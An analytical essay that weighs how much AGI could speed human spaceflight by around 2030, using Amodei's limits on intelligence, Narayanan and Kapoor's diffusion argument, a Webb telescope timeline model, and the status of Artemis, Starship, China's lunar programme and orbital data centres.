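In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks how much a very intelligent AI could get done in a few years. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics and applies it to what he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". Extra intelligence speeds up a project only if a lack of intelligence was holding it up, just as hiring more pilots helps an air force only if it has planes for them to fly.

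The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Millions of copies of it run at once, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He names five things that would still limit it, and all five apply to space travel.

| Limit | Amodei's example | An example from space travel |
|---|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate | Good launch dates for Mars come about every 26 months |
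| Missing data | Particle physicists have too few measurements to choose between theories | Nobody has measured what Martian gravity does to a growing child |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict the orbits of three bodies far ahead in general | A sealed ecosystem can drift for years before it fails |
| Constraints from people | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Launch licences, treaties and annual budgets |
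| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | A signal from Proxima Centauri takes 4.24 years |

Amodei expects the first four to loosen with time. For example, an AI could design a better particle accelerator to give physicists the data they need. It could also find laboratory tests that replace some animal experiments. So intelligence would achieve less than one might hope at first, and more later.

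For biology, he guesses that AI could produce 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in five to ten years. He is even open to a thousand years' worth in that time, but he very much doubts that anyone could get a hundred years' worth in one year. Both would mean at least a hundredfold acceleration, but one year is too short because experiments come in rounds. Researchers can run any number of experiments side by side, but they need the results of one round to plan the next, so the first year produces little.

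If engineers need three landings on Mars and want to apply the lessons of each to the next, at least four years and four months will pass between the first launch and the third, however many ships they send each time. Favourable launch dates fall around the end of 2028 and in early 2031. An AGI that arrived in the middle of 2029 therefore could not send anything to Mars by an efficient route until 2031, after the 2030 start that Hassabis gives.

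One reader objected on the forum LessWrong, under *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, that Amodei seems to assume AI will stop improving once it is slightly better than the best people. Amodei had partly answered this in a footnote. He thinks AI will probably build better AI, but with less effect than people imagine, because intelligence has diminishing returns. The objection is fair for problems like engine design, where a much more intelligent AI might find a much better solution. It has less force for waiting times, because intelligence can't change the distance to Mars.

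Amodei's best evidence for high returns is CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but it took them about 25 years to realize they could use it on other organisms. They had the materials all that time but lacked the idea. If many such discoveries are waiting, a large number of very good researchers could make them quickly.

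Spaceflight has had long delays too, but a lack of ideas doesn't explain the best-known ones. DC-X, an American experimental rocket, took off and landed upright in 1993, 22 years before SpaceX landed a booster that had launched satellites. Engineers tested nuclear thermal engines on the ground in the 1960s, but nobody has flown one. In both cases people knew roughly what to do but lacked the money. By contrast, nobody knows how to build a fusion engine light enough for a starship. Intelligence is therefore scarcest for travel to other stars, which would also need the largest construction and the longest tests.

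Amodei doesn't predict any of this. Space isn't one of the five areas he discusses, and he mentions space exploration as one of the subjects that make talk about AI sound like science fiction. He also thinks that copying a human mind into a computer, which would make passengers much easier to transport, probably won't happen within the five to ten years he considers.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's slow diffusion

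The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but gradually. They treat inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and the slow change in how people and organizations work as separate stages, each with its own limits on how fast it can go.

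In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they write that AI's effects will be slow even if its abilities keep growing rapidly, so how well a new model performs shouldn't change anybody's mind about the argument. They think most of the obstacles are outside the AI, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the problems the delay causes.

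Narayanan gives more historical examples in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the gains came in the 1920s, after they had rearranged their buildings around the motors. He also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would beat them within five years. Forecasters now expect the number of radiologists to grow for decades.

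Narayanan's most up-to-date argument is about software, where AI now writes most of the code but the number of employed engineers is still growing. He explained why in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. About a third of the job is deciding what to build, a third is writing it, and a third is checking it, delivering it and taking responsibility for it. So far AI has mostly shortened the writing. If AI wrote the code instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would go only one and a half times as fast.

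Mounk replied that AI may learn to do the other two-thirds as well, which is the obvious weakness of the argument. Checking software also takes intelligence, and a company founded around AI could organize itself differently. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their newsletter that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, so METR's findings at Anthropic are some evidence against their view. Narayanan doesn't think a company that hands more tasks to AI is necessarily making faster progress, because people still do the hard-to-specify work between the tasks.

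The diffusion argument, including Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest examples, also applies more to the radical abundance Hassabis predicts than to rockets. For electricity to become almost free, thousands of companies and local governments have to approve and build power plants and lines. American power projects that started up in 2023 had typically asked to join the grid about five years earlier. A rocket company can adopt AI as soon as its owner wants to, without having to change the habits of millions of customers. A spacecraft builder would first run into the limits Amodei describes, especially tests and suppliers.

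Amodei, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that much of what slows projects down lies outside the AI. Amodei thinks a good enough AI will find ways around most of it in five to ten years, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think people and institutions will set the pace for much longer. Their *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, adds that a company's announcement of AGI would have no immediate effect on the world. If they are right, AGI could arrive when Hassabis expects and 2030 would still be an ordinary year.

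### Proofs, crystals and drugs

AI solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, some of them within days. Rodriguez mentions one that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years, the Jacobian conjecture. It concerns formulas that use addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, if such formulas pass a certain test, formulas of the same kind can always reverse them. AI helped find formulas that pass the test but can't be reversed.

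They were extremely hard to find but are easy to check. Anyone with a computer can run the test, then enter two different lists and see that they give the same result, so no formula could tell which list came first. A wrong guess uses only some computing time, and the next guess can follow at once, without ordering parts or waiting for anything to grow.

This is very strong evidence that AI can now have ideas that the best people missed for generations. It weakens any argument that a starship engine is too hard for a machine to think of. But Amodei's limits matter least in mathematics, so the pace of progress there is a poor guide to fields that work with physical things.

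In chemistry, AI can predict new materials faster than laboratories can make and test them. In 2023 DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had predicted 380,000 new crystals that should be stable. By then, laboratories around the world had independently made 736 of the program's predicted structures, or about one for every 500 on the list. A robot laboratory can work day and night, but each sample still has to spend hours in a furnace, and a chemist then has to test whether the crystal is useful.

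Drugs take longer still. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a new target for a lung disease and design a drug for it. In early 2021, after about 18 months, it had a candidate ready for safety studies, a stage that often takes several years to reach. More than four years later, in June 2025, the company published the results of a mid-stage trial with 71 patients, and larger trials still lay ahead. AI had shortened the desk work, but it hadn't sped up the changes in patients' lungs that the trials had to measure.

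Amodei points out that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in about nine months because the benefit was so large. A better engine might have the same advantage, since engineers can measure its thrust in an afternoon, but they would still have to run it for years to show that it lasts for decades.

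### How much faster could NASA have built Webb?

The James Webb Space Telescope shows how these limits add up in a single project. NASA built it with the European and Canadian space agencies. Much of its technology was new, and it had to work on the first attempt because nobody could reach it for repairs in its orbit around the Sun, 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. A starship would have the same difficulties. NASA began studying designs in 1996 and hoped to launch in 2007, but the telescope launched on 25 December 2021, about 25 and a half years after the studies began.

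Engineers designed some parts while building others, so any division of that time is an estimate. The estimate here assigns each period to whatever delayed the launch most.

Design and analysis account for about eight years. The early studies and the choice of a main contractor lasted until 2002. The final review of the whole design came in 2010, but much of the hardware already existed by then.

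**Manufacture and assembly** took about eight more years. The mirror alone, made of 18 beryllium segments, took about seven. Metal changes shape as it cools, and the telescope works at around −230 °C, so technicians had to chill each segment, measure how it had warped, warm it and polish it to cancel the warping.

**Testing and repairs** took roughly six years. In 2017 the telescope spent about 100 days in a vacuum chamber in Houston, much of it cooling and warming slowly to avoid damage. In 2018 some fasteners came off the sunshield cover during a noise test. A review board found that this and other avoidable human errors had delayed the project by about a year and a half.

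**Funding and approval** explain the remaining three and a half years. An independent panel concluded in 2010 that budgeting and management, not technology, had caused the delays. In 2011 a committee of the House of Representatives voted to cancel the telescope, and NASA had to draw up a new plan.

If D is the time spent on design, R is all the remaining time, and AI makes design s times as fast, the project takes

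T = D/s + R

years. However large s becomes, T can never fall below R, which is 17.5 years here. The table applies this to Webb. Its last column makes the more generous assumption that AI also halves the time for manufacture and testing.

| Years spent on | As it happened | Design twice as fast | Design ten times as fast | Design ten times as fast, manufacture and testing twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
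| Design and analysis | 8 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Manufacture and assembly | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Testing and repairs | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Funding and approval | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Total | 25.5 | 21.5 | 18.3 | 11.3 |

The eight years for design could easily be wrong by two years either way. AI would have saved three years if design took six and AI only halved that, or nine years if design took ten and AI made it ten times as fast. Faster design alone would therefore have saved 12 to 35 percent of the total, and NASA would still have needed 16.5 to 22.5 years.

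This range assumes that the better designer would have produced much the same telescope. That may be too pessimistic, because a very good designer might have made the telescope simpler to build, with fewer folds and fasteners in the sunshield. The range also assumes that engineers wouldn't have used the extra intelligence to attempt something harder, as they often do.

The generous column is easier to defend than it may look. An AI that watched every step might have prevented most of the human errors, which would account for half of the saving in testing. Robots that build more robots could cut manufacturing time by more than half if they worked as well as their advocates expect. However, the cold tests would still take months, because a large object cools slowly in a vacuum.

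Money can also speed things up a great deal. Without the three and a half years of funding and approval delays, the total in the last column falls to 7.8 years. NASA landed people on the Moon just over eight years after President Kennedy proposed it in 1961, using slide rules and room-sized computers. Its funding peaked in 1966 at more than 4 percent of the federal budget. Apollo is strong evidence that big projects don't have to take 25 years, but it shows the value of resolve at least as much as the value of intelligence.

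If a government or company started work on a machine as difficult as Webb on the day AGI arrives, between October 2028 and October 2029, faster design alone would have it ready between 2045 and 2052. If manufacture and testing also went twice as fast, it would be ready in 2040 or 2041, and with unlimited money and instant approval as well, in 2036 or 2037. In the faster cases, design would take about ten months, so by the end of 2030 an AGI could have finished the drawings and the builders would be making the first parts. A starship would be a much larger job than Webb, a telescope that weighs about six tonnes.

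## What space programmes plan for the years around 2030

Spacecraft take years to build and test, so nearly everything that could launch in 2030 was already in development at the end of 2026. The most ambitious projects would put people on the Moon.

### NASA's return to the Moon

Artemis is NASA's programme to land astronauts on the Moon for the first time since 1972 and then build a base near its south pole. It has flown twice, sending an uncrewed Orion capsule around the Moon in 2022 (Artemis I) and four astronauts in April 2026 (Artemis II).

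The next crew will stay in Earth orbit. Under the plan NASA (2026) presented in October, the four astronauts of Artemis III will spend 14 days there in 2027, practising docking with test versions of two lunar landers, Blue Origin's Blue Moon and SpaceX's Starship. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) gives summer as the target. The crew will spend two days checking Blue Moon's cabin but won't enter Starship, which will stay docked for only about two hours, according to TecnoAndroid's *Artemis III, Parmitano testerà il docking con i lander lunari*. Artemis IV is supposed to land on the Moon in 2028, using whichever lander is ready first.

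In March 2019 the US government set 2024 as the deadline for landing people on the Moon. Universe Today's *NASA, SpaceX Illustrate Key Moments of Artemis Lunar Lander Mission* later gave September 2026 as the earliest date, Scientific American gave 2027, and the date is now 2028. If each deadline means the end of the year, seven and a half years of work have brought the landing only about three and a half years closer. At that rate, NASA would land people in the middle of 2031. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the rocket and capsule have now carried a crew and two companies are competing to supply the lander. But traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of a NASA landing at only 30 percent by the end of 2028 and 42 percent by the end of 2029, as Thomas reports in *Elon Musk Says Starship Needs Just 6–8 Refueling Launches to Reach Moon*.

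The largest untested step is getting the crew back off the Moon. SpaceX plans to land a Starship there without people in late 2027. NASA requires this ship to lift off again but not to reach lunar orbit, so the first Starship to fly from the surface to orbit could have astronauts aboard. Blue Origin's test does include reaching orbit. SpaceX's test ship also doesn't need life support or the lift that will carry astronauts 35 metres down from the cabin, according to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). If the lift broke while astronauts were outside, they would currently have no other way back in. NASA's inspector general warns in *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* that NASA could not rescue a stranded crew.

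NASA's independent safety panel wants the agency to reconsider the mission. Smith (2026), in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*, reports that the panel intends to recommend a more balanced approach to risk and a detailed plan for every test. Following that advice might well delay the landing, which NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, is determined to achieve before President Trump leaves office in January 2029.

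A base would come later. In December 2025 Trump ordered NASA to establish the "initial elements" of a permanent lunar outpost by 2030. *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026) gives a date of about 2032 for a Moon base. Robots could deliver the first elements, so people may not be living there in 2030 even if NASA fulfils the order.

### Starship's first fifteen flights

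SpaceX wants Starship to launch satellites, carry astronauts to the Moon and eventually take settlers to Mars. The rocket is 124 metres tall and consists of the Super Heavy booster and an upper stage called Ship. It flew twice in 2023, four times in 2024 and five times in 2025, according to Astronomy's *FAA grounds SpaceX Starship after V3 debut* (2026). Several of those flights ended in explosions.

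SpaceX flew the larger third version of Starship four times between May and November 2026. On the July flight the booster exploded as it hit the water, but Ship, the upper stage, released 20 satellites, as Cameron and Kovac (2026) describe in *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight*. Ship reached orbit for the first time in September. On 13 November it flew again, released 26 satellites, circled the Earth 14 times and returned to Texas, where two mechanical arms on the launch tower caught a Ship for the first time. The booster's own return was called off because of a low-fuel alarm, and SpaceX lost it in the Gulf of Mexico, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*.

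SpaceX has therefore recovered both kinds of stage, but never both from the same flight. It has reflown two boosters but no Ship. The next test could take place on 16 December at the earliest, according to TuttoTech's *Starship Flight 16 potrebbe arrivare il 16 dicembre* (2026). SpaceX hasn't confirmed the date, and the test may slip into 2027.

Elon Musk is aiming for 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030. Going from four launches in 2026 to 10,000 in 2030 would require the yearly number to double about every four months. SpaceX's Falcon 9, the most frequently launched rocket in the world, made 165 flights in 2025, fifteen years after its first. Even 2 percent of Musk's target, or 200 launches a year, would exceed that.

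### Filling a ship's tanks in orbit

Starship uses most of its propellant getting into orbit, so other ships must refill it before it can go on to the Moon or Mars. For Artemis IV, SpaceX would first launch a depot, a Starship used as a storage tank. Tanker Starships would then dock with it one after another and transfer methane and liquid oxygen. Next, the lander would launch and fill up. *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (Dinner, 2026) describes refuelling in two places, low Earth orbit and a separate "final tanking orbit". The lander would then meet Orion, which brings the crew, and push it towards the Moon.

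Pumping a liquid is harder in weightlessness, because it drifts around the tank and may leave gas at the outlet. The ships can fire small thrusters to settle the liquid at one end. They also have to keep it cold, since oxygen boils at −183 °C and methane at −161 °C.

Spacecraft have transferred conventional propellants in orbit since 1978, but nobody has moved hundreds of tonnes of very cold propellant from one ship to another. Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) reports that Starship has moved a few tonnes of oxygen between its own tanks. SpaceX plans to try a transfer between two ships in early 2027. In 2025, it expected to try this in 2026, as Klotz reported in *SpaceX Doubles Down On NASA Moon Lander After Ding From Duffy*.

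Estimates of how many tanker launches the Moon landing needs range from 6 to around 22. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, said the latest figure he knew of was around 22. Musk replied that it would be 6 to 8. NASA's Artemis programme manager, Jeremy Parsons, said the agency was not expecting as many as 22 and that Musk's figure was closer to SpaceX's plans. However, Isaacman called the lower number the "ultimate potential end state".

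Rochefort (2026), in *Le mystère d’Artemis*, attributes the differences to how much each tanker carries and how much propellant boils away. A simple calculation shows how much these matter. Suppose the lander needs 1,500 tonnes and the depot loses 5 tonnes a day. If each tanker delivers D tonnes and the tankers arrive t days apart, each flight adds D − 5t tonnes, so the number of flights is

N = 1,500 / (D − 5t)

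rounded up. The inputs are only illustrative, but they produce numbers close to the published ones:

| Delivered by each tanker | Days between tankers | Net gain per flight | Flights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tonnes | 1 | 195 tonnes | 8 |
| 100 tonnes | 1 | 95 tonnes | 16 |
| 100 tonnes | 6 | 70 tonnes | 22 |
| 100 tonnes | 60 | None | The depot never fills |

The last row is roughly the pace of Starship's test flights in 2026. A depot that lost 300 tonnes of propellant between 100-tonne deliveries would always be empty before the next one arrived. SpaceX can solve this with better insulation or bigger tankers, but it also needs to launch much more often, which is the main reason catching both stages matters. Greenwood (2026) points out in *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* that November's catch did not show that a Ship can fly again quickly.

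AGI could help design the insulation and plan the launches, but SpaceX would still have to measure the losses in orbit. Blue Origin has reduced its dependence on refuelling with a revised plan that uses four launches, including the lander's, and separate stages to push the lander towards the Moon. NASA's chances of landing in 2028 may therefore depend less on Starship than they did a year ago.

### Musk's dates for Mars

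A Starship bound for Mars would also have to refuel in orbit, so the test in early 2027 matters for both destinations. In a 2017 talk that The Space Review recalled in 2025, Musk said he hoped to land two cargo ships on Mars in 2022 and send people in 2024. In 2024 he moved the first uncrewed landings to 2026 and the first crew to 2028. The 2026 launch opportunity is now passing, and SpaceX has not yet transferred fuel between two ships.

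In February 2026 Musk said that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which he thought possible in less than ten years. He said the company would begin building a city on Mars in about five to seven years, or between 2031 and 2033. Even if the first people left in 2031, they would go seven years later than the 2024 date he planned in 2017.

SpaceX's plans still deserve attention despite Musk's record, because the company now routinely lands and reuses boosters, as he promised for years it would. His dates are a better guide to what SpaceX will work on than to when it will succeed, so his change of plan in February suggests that people are less likely to be on Mars around 2030.

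### China's simpler route

China wants to land astronauts on the Moon before 2030. It announced this goal in 2023, and officials said in October 2025 that they were on course. China's target date has therefore slipped much less than NASA's, although China also chose its date after NASA did, when it knew more about its rockets.

China's plan for a crewed Moon landing needs only two launches and no tankers. One Long March 10 rocket would carry a lander called Lanyue, and another would carry the crew in a capsule called Mengzhou. They would dock in orbit around the Moon, and two astronauts would go down to the surface. China's robotic missions Chang'e 5 and Chang'e 6 did much of this in 2020 and 2024, when they landed, took off again, docked in lunar orbit and brought samples home. In August 2025 engineers also tested Lanyue's landing and take-off on the ground in Hebei province. The largest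 untested step is doing the whole trip with people, since no Chinese crew has gone beyond low Earth orbit.

China could well land before the United States does, because it has fewer new things to get right. Its simpler approach would be a disadvantage later, when building a base that needs a lot of cargo, because Lanyue can carry far less than Starship is meant to. China and Russia aim to complete the basic version of a research station near the Moon's south pole by 2035. Robots would do much of the early work there, with people visiting for short periods.

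Neither government's landing date depends on AGI. People walking on the Moon in 2030 would be repeating what twelve Americans did between 1969 and 1972.

### Nuclear engines and interstellar probes

NASA and the American defence research agency DARPA planned to test a nuclear thermal rocket called DRACO in orbit in 2027, but cancelled it in 2025. One reason was that launches had become cheaper, so a more efficient engine no longer seemed worth the cost.

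In March 2026 NASA announced a different nuclear mission, Space Reactor-1 Freedom, which would deliver small helicopters to Mars using engines powered by electricity from a reactor. NASA wants to launch it before the end of 2028. The largest untested step is running the reactor and the engines together on a trip between planets. The United States has flown only one reactor in space, in 1965.

The mission would be valuable for travel within the Solar System, but engines of this kind are far too slow for reaching other stars, so a 2028 launch would hardly be the start of interstellar travel.

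No space agency has a funded mission to another star. The closest detailed proposal is Interstellar Probe, a design from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory for studying the gas and magnetic fields just outside the Sun's influence. The proposed launch date is 2036 at the earliest, and NASA has not funded the mission. The probe would travel about twice as fast as Voyager 1. At that speed it would take about 38,000 years to cover the distance to Proxima, and it would stop working long before then. Breakthrough Starshot aimed at another star, but its organizers have paused the work.

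### What AI does in space now

Rovers on Mars need some independence, because a driver on Earth would wait minutes to see each movement. NASA's Perseverance has chosen its own path around rocks since 2021. In December 2025 it also made two drives, 456 metres in total, along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude studied pictures taken from orbit and marked a series of points for the rover to follow. Engineers checked the commands in a simulator before sending them to Mars.

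Engineers expected this method to halve the time they spent planning routes. In October 2026 Aerospace America also reported that an onboard planning system had made a rover more productive. These gains would be larger farther from Earth, where messages take hours. But faster planning does not raise Perseverance's top speed, which is only about 150 metres an hour on flat ground. AI lets scientists do more with a rover that has already arrived, though it does not get the next one there sooner.

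Satellites can also make some decisions themselves. In a 2025 test, a small satellite photographed the ground ahead of it, used AI to look for clouds and decided where to point its camera, all within 90 seconds. Ship and its booster steer themselves to the launch tower, though this relies mostly on conventional guidance software. NASA still requires its lunar landers to let the crew take over. NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether Starship meets this rule, and the inspector general fears that automation could become the only way to land. Reliable automation could make flights safer, but people first have to agree on how much testing would prove it reliable.

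The fastest recent improvements to Artemis seem to have had ordinary causes. NASA cut processing times for the Artemis III hardware by about half, and its engineers redesigned, built and tested a fuel-line part in five months for about a tenth of an outside supplier's estimate. Parsons credited the agency's own expertise. AI may have helped, but NASA did not credit it with any of the savings.

### Data centres in orbit

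AI may help spaceflight more by increasing demand for it than by improving its engineering. Data centres need a lot of electricity, and in November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher to find out whether solar-powered satellites could do the computing instead. The satellites would carry Google's AI chips, fly close together and exchange data by laser. A solar panel in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, and Google calculated that it could produce up to eight times as much energy as the same panel on Earth.

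Google and the satellite company Planet planned to launch two prototype satellites for a data centre in orbit by early 2027. The chips have survived radiation tests on the ground, but nobody has yet run a large group of satellites as a single data centre. The satellites would have to stay within a few hundred metres of each other and radiate away all their heat, since there is no air to cool them. Google thinks orbiting data centres could compete with those on Earth if launch prices fall to about $200 a kilogram, about a twentieth of Falcon 9's advertised price. It expects prices to reach that level by the mid-2030s.

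SpaceX's plans are much larger. Wall reports that the company's proposed Starmind network would have a million satellites, whereas Starlink, the largest network so far, has about 11,000. Even if every Starship carried 60 satellites, SpaceX would need nearly 17,000 launches, which would take a century at Falcon 9's 2025 launch rate. The plan gives SpaceX a strong commercial reason to make Starship fly often, and settlers could later benefit from the cheaper flights.

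Google and SpaceX are considering running AI in orbit because it needs more energy than they can easily get on Earth. If they do, that would support Hassabis's belief that AI will open up space, but for almost the opposite reason to his. He hopes fusion will make electricity on Earth nearly free, which would greatly weaken one of the best business cases for thousands of launches.

### Visits, bases, settlements and starships

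| Kind of travel | Plans with a date before 2035 | State of the work in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | American Moon landing in 2028; Chinese Moon landing before 2030 | Funded, with landers in development |
| Staffed bases | NASA's Moon base by about 2032 | Depends on landers that have not yet carried anyone |
| Settlements | SpaceX to begin a city on Mars between 2031 and 2033 | A stated goal, without a tested ship or habitat |
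| Interstellar missions | None | Starshot paused; Interstellar Probe unfunded |

The visits are the most likely to happen. At least one of the two landings will probably take place by the early 2030s, even with further delays. A staffed base by 2035 is plausible if cargo landings become routine, though the first crews would probably stay for only weeks or months.

Musk's planned cities are the only entry in the settlement row. Starting to build a city falls far short of having families live in one, and SpaceX has not shown how it would keep them supplied or whether children could grow up healthy in low gravity. No government or company has a credible plan to have families living in such a city before 2035.

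Nor does anyone have a funded plan to launch people, or even a probe, to another star before then.
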